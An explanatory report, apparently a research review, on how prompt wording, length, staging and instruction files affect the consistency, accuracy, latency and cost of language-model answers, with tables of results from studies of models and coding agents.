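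More consistent answers weren't necessarily safer. On a question about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, the base version of Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A user who asked again in a different way could notice that the base model was uncertain, but the instruction-tuned model would repeat its mistake.

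Ganesh and colleagues also found that common methods for detecting hallucinations were better at separating consistent answers from inconsistent ones than right answers from wrong ones. Adding documents from a search system made more answers consistently correct but introduced another source of variation, because rewording a question could change which documents the system found.

The percentages are specific to this test. A question counted as inconsistent if even one version of the prompt changed the answer, so testing more versions can only raise the figure. All 16 models are old, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The study varied wording and order but not the amount of detail, so it doesn't show whether a more detailed prompt would make answers more repeatable.

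### When every run makes the same mistake

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* tested whether agreement between repeated answers is a sign that a coding prompt is clear. It used versions of 378 small Python tasks from the MBPP collection, rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers compared how the programs behaved on the same inputs.

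Although unclear descriptions made the programs less consistent on average, all ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the unclear tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect. They often agreed on the wrong behaviour, as these results for GPT-4.1-mini show:

| Defect in the description | All ten programs alike | All ten alike and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% |
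| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% |

When all ten programs agreed, they were wrong 46% of the time for ambiguous descriptions, 58% for incomplete ones and 87% for contradictory ones. With the original descriptions, all ten programs agreed and were wrong on only 11.1% of tasks.

Some of the original descriptions were unclear too. One asked for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed data types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. Given 7, 9.5 and "pear", such a program returns 9.5 instead of 7. Rerunning the prompt doesn't reveal this ambiguity, but adding "consider only whole numbers" to the description would remove it.

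Clarifying questions helped less than they might have because the system asked them only when the programs disagreed. In a simulation where a second model played the user, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below its 75.8% with the original descriptions. On the remaining 48.7% of tasks, the final programs agreed on a wrong solution.

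Ten matching programs are also weak evidence that an eleventh would match. At 95% confidence, a program that behaves differently could still appear in up to about 26% of runs. With 25 programs per task, the share of unclear MBPP tasks on which all programs behaved alike fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%.

The researchers deliberately introduced defects into the descriptions and counted answers as wrong if they failed tests based on the original task. A model can't always infer the intended behaviour from a contradictory description, so the exact rates may differ for ordinary requests. However, the example of the mixed list shows that the problem also occurs without deliberate changes.

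### Do longer instruction lists make answers less stable?

Long lists of rules probably make answers less stable as a model approaches its limit. Two runs will treat a rule the same way about 98% of the time if the model keeps it in 99% of runs, but only 50% of the time if the model keeps it in half of them. Kutomanov notes that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less stable when they began to miss words on long keyword lists.

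Much longer lists of rules can make models fail consistently. In Eliav's experiment, nearly every essay written with 80 rules broke at least one, though not necessarily the same one each time.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also affect reliability. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. They built a set of ten related prompts from each one by rewording it, changing its task or requirement (to around 450 words, for instance), or adding a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. A model passed a set only if it succeeded on all ten.

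GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the sets, a relative fall of 18.3%. Much of this fall comes from compounding, since a model with a 95.9% chance of succeeding on each prompt, independent of the others, would pass 66% of the sets. GPT-5 did better because its failures were concentrated in certain sets.

For four other models, Dong and colleagues separated the effect of repetition by also running each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1:

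| Model | Original prompt, one run | Original prompt, all ten runs | Ten related prompts, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Changing the prompt lowered the pass rate by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it did. Rewording lowered it least, and most models handled it well. Adding or changing a requirement typically lowered it more, even though the program checked only the original requirements when a new one was added. An extra instruction can therefore make a model less likely to follow the existing ones.

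Very precise requirements may be hard to meet reliably too. In a pilot test of Qwen3-8B with word limits from 50 to 800, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610 words" could make many prompts fail. The model was especially sensitive when the prompt asked for "around" a given number of words, which rules out answers that are too short as well as too long.

These tests measure whether answers meet their requirements, but they don't measure how similar the answers are to each other. A long list of style rules could make a model's essays more similar while making each essay less likely to follow every rule.

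### When the model changes

*Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a provider may replace a model without changing its name, so the same prompt can start producing different answers. Stating requirements in the prompt offers some protection, since the model updates that Yang and colleagues tested broke unstated requirements almost twice as often as stated ones.

An update can also improve repeatability. Llama-3.1-70B passed 57.1% of the sets built by Dong and colleagues, while Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, passed 71.0% with the same prompts. A developer who needs stable behaviour can keep using one dated version while the provider offers it, and rerun a fixed set of test prompts before switching to the next.

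## What is gained and lost by splitting a task into stages?

Splitting a task into separate calls to a model can make each step more reliable and lets someone check the work between steps, but an uncaught error affects every later step. Revealing the requirements a few at a time over a conversation usually gives worse results than stating them all at once. Listing the steps inside a single prompt seems to help less than making separate calls.

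### Three forms of staging

Suppose someone wants a model to summarise a report, check the figures in the summary and put the result in a table. They could do this in three ways:

- Steps in one prompt: the user attaches the report and asks for a summary, then a check of every figure, then a table. The model does everything in one answer.
- A chain of separate calls: a program sends the report and asks for a summary. It then sends the report and the summary in a fresh prompt and asks for corrections. Finally, it sends only the corrected summary and asks for a table.
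- Several turns: the user makes the same three requests one after another in a single conversation. Each time, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), which classifies ways of dividing tasks, describes systems that choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, instead of fixing the whole chain in advance.

In the chain, the call that makes the table has only formatting rules to follow, which helps because models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. A person or program can also correct the figures before the model makes the table. But the last call doesn't receive the report, so it can't restore a finding that the summary left out.

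Staging also makes the model process the same text repeatedly. If the report is 10,000 tokens long and each version of the summary is 300, the single prompt contains about 10,000 tokens. The chain's three prompts total about 20,600 tokens, and the conversation's total about 30,900.

### One prompt against a chain

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, compared the first two forms directly. Models drafted a summary of a news article, criticised it and revised it, either in three calls or in one. GPT-4 then compared each result with a summary that it had written in one step, without revision. These are the results for 100 articles when GPT-4 also did the writing:

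| Method | Better than one-step summary | Tie | Worse | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one prompt | 53 | 29 | 18 | 29% |
| Chain of three calls | 77 | 14 | 9 | 54% |

The chain's advantage may partly reflect the length of its summaries, since language models acting as judges often favour longer answers. Its summaries contained more irrelevant information than the single prompt's. When two postgraduate students compared the methods on 30 articles, they preferred GPT-4's chain 14 times and the single prompt 8 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

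Sun and colleagues suspect that a model asked to draft, criticize and revise a summary in a single prompt writes a weak draft so that it has something to fix. With GPT-3.5, the single prompt produced much better criticism but worse final summaries, which fits this idea. GPT-4's drafts don't fit it, since they beat the one-step summaries 34 times and lost 26 times.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found a similar pattern when models had to decide whether to risk a wrong answer to a question. In high-risk settings, a single prompt that listed the necessary skills as steps rarely did better than one that simply explained the risk. A chain of prompts consistently did better, and it made models far more likely to calculate the expected value of answering.

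*EffGen* (2026) reports that chains of three or four steps raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 62.5% to 86% across research, analysis and coding tasks. The researchers were testing their own software for running such chains.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) describes a company team that first used one comprehensive prompt to write technical specifications. The model left out sections of the template, with no notice that they were missing, and filled others with generic text. The team then split the task into separate phases for structure, content and validation. The paper is a case study and does not include a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

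Separate calls therefore seem to work better than steps in one prompt, but the controlled evidence comes from old or small models. Separate calls also let a model write more text in total, so a fair test would let it write as much text in response to the single prompt.

### Errors carried from stage to stage

If nothing corrects a failure, the stages' chances of success multiply, as they do for rules in a list. Ten independent stages that each succeed 98% of the time will all succeed about 82% of the time.

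A single prompt that asks for the same ten steps can also fail at any of them. If doing everything at once lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the overall success rate is only 74%, and the chain is still the better choice.

Checks can improve these odds considerably. Suppose a check after each stage catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and triggers one new attempt with the same 98% chance of success. Each stage then succeeds about 99.6% of the time, and all ten succeed 96% of the time. A real check will sometimes reject good work or introduce a new mistake.

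Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up without checks. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields of work and pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. Each edit was a separate call, and any difference from the original document after both edits was an error.

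| Model | Similarity to original after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Multiplication rule's prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

The rule overstates the damage, probably because the errors were concentrated in certain documents. Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly but badly damaged other kinds of files. Even so, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average.

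Results after two edits poorly predicted results after the longer chain. Kimi K2.5 started at 91.1%, almost level with GPT-5, but finished nearly 16 points ahead. A developer therefore has to test the whole chain as well as its individual stages.

These losses are probably larger than those in the report example, because the models usually had to rewrite entire documents 20 times. A chain that passes on a short summary has fewer stages and less text to corrupt.

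### Requirements revealed over several turns

A user can spread the requirements of a task, rather than the work itself, over several turns of a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready, then reveals one more detail per turn.

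Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the details came over several turns instead of in one prompt. Putting the same pieces into one list preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over two turns was enough to lower performance.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. At temperature 0, the gap was still about 30 points.

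The models often answered too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers after the user had supplied the real details. Repeating the details helped only partly, as these average scores on four of the tasks show:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
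| One detail per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating all earlier details each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, then all details in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contained everything in the list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, evidently because the earlier conversation still interfered.

Newer models have the same weakness, though it may be milder. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on these models and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

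In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method and measured losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. They then replayed the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 on coding, where earlier drafts were apparently useful.

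Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when ten models answered questions using a search system. Revealing each question's clues over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, even though each conversation was scored by its best attempt. Repeating earlier clues nearly eliminated the loss for some search methods, because it improved the search as well as the prompt.

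*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training recovered 75–100% of the loss, so the weakness isn't inherent to conversation. However, the smallest model became worse at single-turn tasks.

These experiments don't show that asking for a summary and then for a table is harmful. Each of those requests is complete when the model receives it, whereas in the experiments the prompts didn't give the full task until the last turn. Laban's team recommends that someone who has revealed requirements gradually have the model summarise them all, then start a new conversation from that summary.

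### Rules that have to last for a whole conversation

Some instructions, such as a word limit, apply to every reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models over 50 turns on rules of this kind taken from real conversations. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

| Rules | Average fall in accuracy from first turn to last |
|---|---|
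| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |

The fall for a single rule was more than 11%, according to the paper's summary. The 63% is partly due to having three rules at the end instead of one. But once all three rules were in force, models that had received them in stages also did worse than models that had received all three at the start.

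When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then declined again. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a recent instruction. The decline depends at least partly on how long ago the user gave the rule.

Some models may not have received the original rule by the end, because the test dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew the context window. This can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, which still fell by 27% in a mixed test where every active rule came from the previous 15 turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, lost at most 12% with one rule but 25% with three.

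### Format rules and reminders

A model can also fail to follow a rule within a single answer when the prompt includes another task. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added an unrelated task to prompts that combined a writing task with a format rule, such as a request for an article in capital letters. Mittal also tested a version that put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow the formatting instructions above. The table shows how often the models followed the rule.

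| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing task and rule | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| With one arithmetic problem added | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| With five problems added | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Heading, rule, five problems and reminder | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

Mittal puts the overall drop at 2–21%, with the largest drop for rules about how the answer ends. When one arithmetic problem was added, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words barely changed. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, but the model can't produce a closing phrase until it has written everything else.

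The prompts suggest another explanation. A model might end the article with the required phrase and then solve the arithmetic problem below it. The checking program would count this as a failure, although the user's instruction arguably applied only to the article.

The reminder version removed that ambiguity by leaving out the writing task, so its scores of 90–100% can't be credited to the reminder alone. In a separate experiment with one to five rules, Mittal compared otherwise matching prompts with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and its effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. Each condition had only about ten prompts, so the extremes may be noise.

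Format rules can also interfere with the task itself. In Mittal's tests, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on a single arithmetic problem from 93% to 86%. Accuracy was only 27% with three problems and a rule, but something other than the rule probably caused much of the drop from 93%. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, and accuracy was higher, at 54%, with five problems and a rule.

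Repeating instructions at the end worked better in the long conversations of the MMMT-IF experiment. Kutomanov infers from this that part of the difficulty is finding rules scattered through the dialogue. In a short prompt the rules are already close by, and Mittal's reminder didn't restate them, so its smaller benefit is unsurprising.

### Scripted steps for reasoning models

Reasoning models already divide problems into steps before they answer, so prescribing the steps may be redundant or impose a worse method. OpenAI's advice against process-heavy prompts reflects this concern. Few if any published experiments have tested the concern by giving a reasoning model the same task with and without prescribed steps.

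The indirect evidence favours leaving more of the execution to the model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, leaving them only the execution. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the conversation contained their own earlier errors, and larger models had the same problem. Reasoning before answering reduced this effect and let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Task length alone is therefore a weaker reason to split up work for a reasoning model.

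But reasoning doesn't make up for missing information. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of the other models when requirements arrived gradually. Their replies were also about a third longer, which left more room for wrong assumptions.

A script can still be useful if it contains something the model couldn't work out. For example, "Check the figures against the audited accounts, because the press release has errors" specifies which source to trust, which makes it a requirement as well as a step. "Check the figures" alone adds little if the model would check them anyway.

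## What does a longer prompt cost in time and money?

Adding a few thousand tokens to a prompt usually delays the answer by less than a tenth of a second. It costs a few cents at most, and a small fraction of a cent if the provider has recently processed the same text. Generating the answer and the reasoning before it usually takes far more time and money. Prompt length matters more when the prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, or when an agent resends a growing history at every step.

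### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A model produces a response in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which it can do because they are all available at the start. It stores their attention keys and values in the KV cache. In the second phase, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. imec's *What is your GPU* explains that without the KV cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

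Microsoft expresses the total delay as a sum:

total time = time to first token + (time per token × tokens written)

Prompt length mainly affects the time to the first token, and answer length determines the rest.

Most of the work in prefill grows in proportion to the prompt, because every token goes through the same multiplications. The attention part grows with the square of the length. Doubling the prompt doubles the number of tokens and also doubles how many others each one is compared with. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the ratio between the two parts for a typical model:

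attention work / other work = T / 8D

Here T is the number of tokens and D is the length of the vector representing each one. In a large model with a D of about 8,000, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined at about 64,000 tokens. At 3,000 tokens, it adds only about 5% to the rest. The formula assumes that every token attends to the entire text in every layer. If tokens attend only to earlier ones, the model can skip about half of these comparisons, so the quadratic part may not exceed the rest until the prompt is longer than the formula suggests.

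A long prompt also slows decoding, because each new token must attend to all the stored keys and values. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, the keys and values for about 8,000 tokens take up 8 GiB of memory, although many models store less.

### Measured delays

Epoch AI, a research group, measured the time to the first token for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply. It also put a new random number near the start of each prompt so that the provider couldn't reuse work from earlier prompts. The waits in the table are calculated from curves Epoch AI fitted to its measurements.

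| Model | Wait at 50,000 tokens | Wait at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 s | 11.2 s | 0.07 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 s | 18.0 s | 0.14 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 s | 27.3 s | 0.23 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 s | 20.1 s | 0.22 s |

For the GPT models, adding the same amount of text caused a longer delay when the prompt was already long. Sonnet's delay grew almost linearly with prompt length. Opus's seemed to as well, but its measurements were noisy. Epoch AI infers that the two companies made different design choices, and that full attention accounts for much less of the computation in the Claude models.

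Even for GPT-5.6 Terra, the quadratic part of the fitted curve doesn't become as large as the linear part until about 690,000 tokens, more than ten times the textbook figure. One possible reason is that OpenAI limits how far back some layers attend, as it did in its open gpt-oss models.

Epoch AI took no measurements below 50,000 tokens, and few people write instructions anywhere near that long. If the fitted curves hold for shorter prompts, another 3,000 tokens would delay Sonnet 5's response by about 0.04 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's by about 0.06 seconds.

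Records of real coding sessions show that both phases were slower with longer inputs. In *TraceLab* (2026), the median wait for the first token in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from about 1.5 seconds with 12,000 input tokens to 2.9 seconds with 185,000. Median decoding speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens per second. For a 1,000-token answer, the slower decoding would add nearly five seconds, compared with about 1.4 seconds from the longer initial wait. These sessions weren't a controlled experiment, so other differences between short and long sessions may have contributed.

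According to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, halving the output may cut the delay by about half, while halving the prompt may cut it by only 1–5%. The guide's examples use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but newer measurements support the rule. At 50 tokens per second, Sonnet 5 would take 20 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's curve, halving a 100,000-token prompt would then save about 3% of the total time, and halving a 10,000-token prompt would save 0.3%.

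For people who run their own models, long prompts can also reduce how many requests the server completes. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B on consumer hardware. The completion rate fell more than twentyfold as requests grew from about 500 tokens to about 33,000. Long prompts were the main limit on how many requests the server could complete, while output length had the largest effect on the delay of a single request.

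### Why a fixed opening is cheap to reuse

If two requests begin with the same text, the model computes the same keys and values for that text. The provider can store them after the first request and load them for the second, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI says its cache holds these numbers, not the tokens. The model still has to process the rest of the prompt and write the answer. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caching doesn't change the response.

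A prompt cache can reuse only the unchanged opening of a prompt. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each later one, so changing a word alters the keys and values of every later token. Anthropic warns that, for this reason, Claude Code can't cache files or segments separately.

Suppose a 10,000-token system prompt begins with the current time. Each request then differs from the last in its first line, and the provider has to process all 10,000 tokens again. If the time comes at the end, the provider can reuse nearly everything before it. With Claude models, the developer should also mark where the stable part ends. If the marked section includes the time, the system saves a new entry for every request and never finds a match.

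Cached text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default and restarts the five minutes each time a request uses it. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes with GPT-5.6 and later models.

Providers don't cache very short prompts, so a longer prompt can occasionally be cheaper. The minimum for recent OpenAI models is 1,024 tokens. Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back usually costs 0.1 times the normal price. Over ten requests, a fixed opening of 221 tokens costs as much as 2,210 ordinary input tokens. Expanding it to 1,024 tokens so that it can be cached reduces the cost to that of about 2,202. OpenAI suggests expanding a prompt only with useful material and checking that the answers don't get worse.

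### A price example

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens.

| Item | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, without caching | 10,000 | $0.08 |
| System prompt, when first stored | 10,000 | $0.10 |
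| System prompt, read from the cache | 10,000 | $0.002 |
| Answer | 2,000 | $0.08 |

For 100 questions, the answers cost $8. The system prompt costs another $8 without caching, or about $0.30 with caching if each request starts within five minutes of the start of the previous one. If the questions arrive ten minutes apart, the developer pays the $0.10 storage price every time, which is 25% more than not caching. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, for which storage costs $0.16 in this example.

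Reading the whole system prompt from the cache costs as much as generating 50 tokens of output. A new instruction can therefore add more to the cost by lengthening the answer than by lengthening the prompt. An instruction that makes every answer 500 tokens longer adds $0.02 per question, ten times the cost of the cached prompt.

Caching also makes conversations cheaper. The input for the three-turn conversation in the last section would cost about $0.25 without caching and $0.11 with it. OpenAI recommends combining the steps of a task into one prompt to avoid the delay of extra requests, although separate requests seem to give better results.

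Some models cost more per token once a prompt exceeds a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to Epoch AI. Trimming a prompt that is just over such a limit can save far more than the price of the deleted tokens.

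### Reasoning and repeated steps

With a reasoning model, most of the wait may come before the visible answer begins. Artificial Analysis measured 232 seconds to the first answer token and an output speed of 103 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort. If the model reasoned at that speed for nearly all of the 232 seconds, it wrote about 24,000 tokens, which would cost about $0.95. The uncached 10,000-token prompt costs $0.08 and would probably add well under a second to the wait.

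The effort setting can therefore matter much more than prompt length. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for a coding test, on which Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum. The model also scored lower at maximum effort than at the setting just below it.

Agents are different because they read far more than they write. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model receives the entire history again. Artificial Analysis used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1, to evaluate Fable 5.2 on its index, which includes many agent tasks.

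At list prices, the output would cost $11,000. The input would cost about $5,700 if every token came from the cache, but $226,000 if none did. Newly storing just 5% of the input in the cache would cost about $14,000, more than all the output. For an agent, keeping the start of the prompt unchanged can save more money than shortening the prompt.

A longer history makes each request cost more, even when the history is cached. Epoch AI gives an example using Claude Opus 5's prices, where a request adds 1,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000. The new input and the output together cost about $0.03. Rereading the history costs another $0.05 if it contains 100,000 tokens, or $0.45 if it contains 900,000. Instructions can also give an agent more to do, and instruction files can raise the cost of coding tasks by about 20%.

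### The cost of formatting

The same facts need more tokens in some formats than in others. Eliav found that, compared with plain lines, the Book of Veyra needed 22% more tokens as prose, 26% more in Markdown and 37% more as tables. These percentages were stable at every length. They would probably be lower for an ordinary system prompt with a few headings, because the Book of Veyra consists of short facts that each need their own markup or sentence.

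At Fable 5.2's prices, turning 10,000 tokens of plain lines into tables would add about 3 cents to an uncached request and less than a tenth of a cent to a cached one. The added cost matters little if the format affects accuracy, as it can with very long texts.

Eliav divides accuracy by relative token cost to compare value for money. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with 128,000 tokens of text, prose scores 0.71, tables 0.63 and plain lines 0.38. This is a sensible way to choose between prose and tables, which were equally accurate. It is less useful when accuracy differs, because it leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. A format that is right half as often gets the same score if it costs half as much.

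### Prompt compression

Prompt compression automatically shortens text before the model reads it. Some programs delete words that seem unimportant, while others replace the text with a summary. Codex, for example, compacts a conversation by default before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

The compression program may remove information needed for the answer, which probably explains why LLMLingua-2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa. That test is especially hard for compression because each answer depends on a detail mentioned only in passing. Compression would probably do less harm to a text that repeats its main points.

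Compression can also cost more than it saves, because it changes the text that the cache has to match. If a program cuts the 10,000-token system prompt to 5,000 tokens by keeping only what is relevant to each question, the start of the prompt differs from one request to the next, and the developer pays the full input price of $0.04 each time. Reading the complete prompt from the cache would cost $0.002. Compression makes more financial sense for long source material that the model will read only once.

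## How much detail helps in real tasks, and how can the right amount be found?

Detail about the task seems to help most, while general standing instructions often raise the cost without measurably improving the answers. No single amount of detail suits every task. A developer can find out which instructions matter by removing them and comparing the answers.

### Instruction files for coding agents

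Many programmers keep a file of standing instructions in each repository, the folder that holds a project's code. A coding agent reads this file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. The file might describe the project's folders, explain how to run the tests and set rules for coding style. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which collects real problems from 11 popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. An agent solved a task if its code changes passed a set of tests. Each agent tried every task once without a file and once with a file it had generated. It also tried the new tasks with the developers' file.

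| Agent and model | No file | File written by the model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, files written by models lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on the new tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The files also raised the average cost by 23% and 20% respectively, and those increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

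The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and cost by about 19%. If the files had no effect on success, a difference at least this large would still occur about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). Success was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the models' files, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.038).

### Why agents followed the files but did no better

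The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with a file it had written. This extra work explains the higher cost, but it seldom determined whether the solution was right.

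Much of the content was also redundant. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models included an overview of the code, but the agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as they did without one. GPT-5.1 Mini took more because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, even though the text was already in its prompt.

When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the repositories, the files written by models raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and outperformed those written by developers. So an overview can help an agent that has no other description of the project.

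They advise leaving out model-written files for now and limiting handwritten ones to instructions that the agent needs and can't find in the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. The experiment supports removing overviews more strongly than removing conventions. A rule about naming or licence notices rarely affects whether the code passes its tests, so the success rate can't show whether the rule was worth including.

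The same study also suggests that detail about the task itself can matter far more. The researchers used an AI agent to rewrite the SWE-bench task descriptions so that they included the steps to reproduce each problem, the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification. With these descriptions and no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%.

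Ordinary users probably couldn't achieve all of this gain, because the agent that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution. It was instructed not to reveal the solution, but it could still describe the required behaviour unusually precisely. Even so, a gain of 14 to 17 points is several times larger than any average effect of the instruction files.

### A smaller test with newer models

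*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked without standing instructions, with the developers' complete instruction file, or with a set of pages about the project that they could consult when needed. Each agent tried each task three times under each condition.

| Agent | No instructions | Complete file | Pages on demand |
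|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri estimates that any effect on success is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but treats these limits as descriptive. In simulations, an experiment of this size detected a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

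After examining attempts that narrowly failed, Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In at least one case, though, the agent may have lacked information. The solution had to refresh an authentication token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. This requirement would be out of place in an instruction file, but a sentence about it in the task description might have been enough.

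The clearest hint of a benefit came from a project whose file contained a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without instructions, 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 times with the pages. With instructions, it finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from one agent on five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern only after looking through the data, so it may be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because an agent can't easily learn how slow the tests are without running them.

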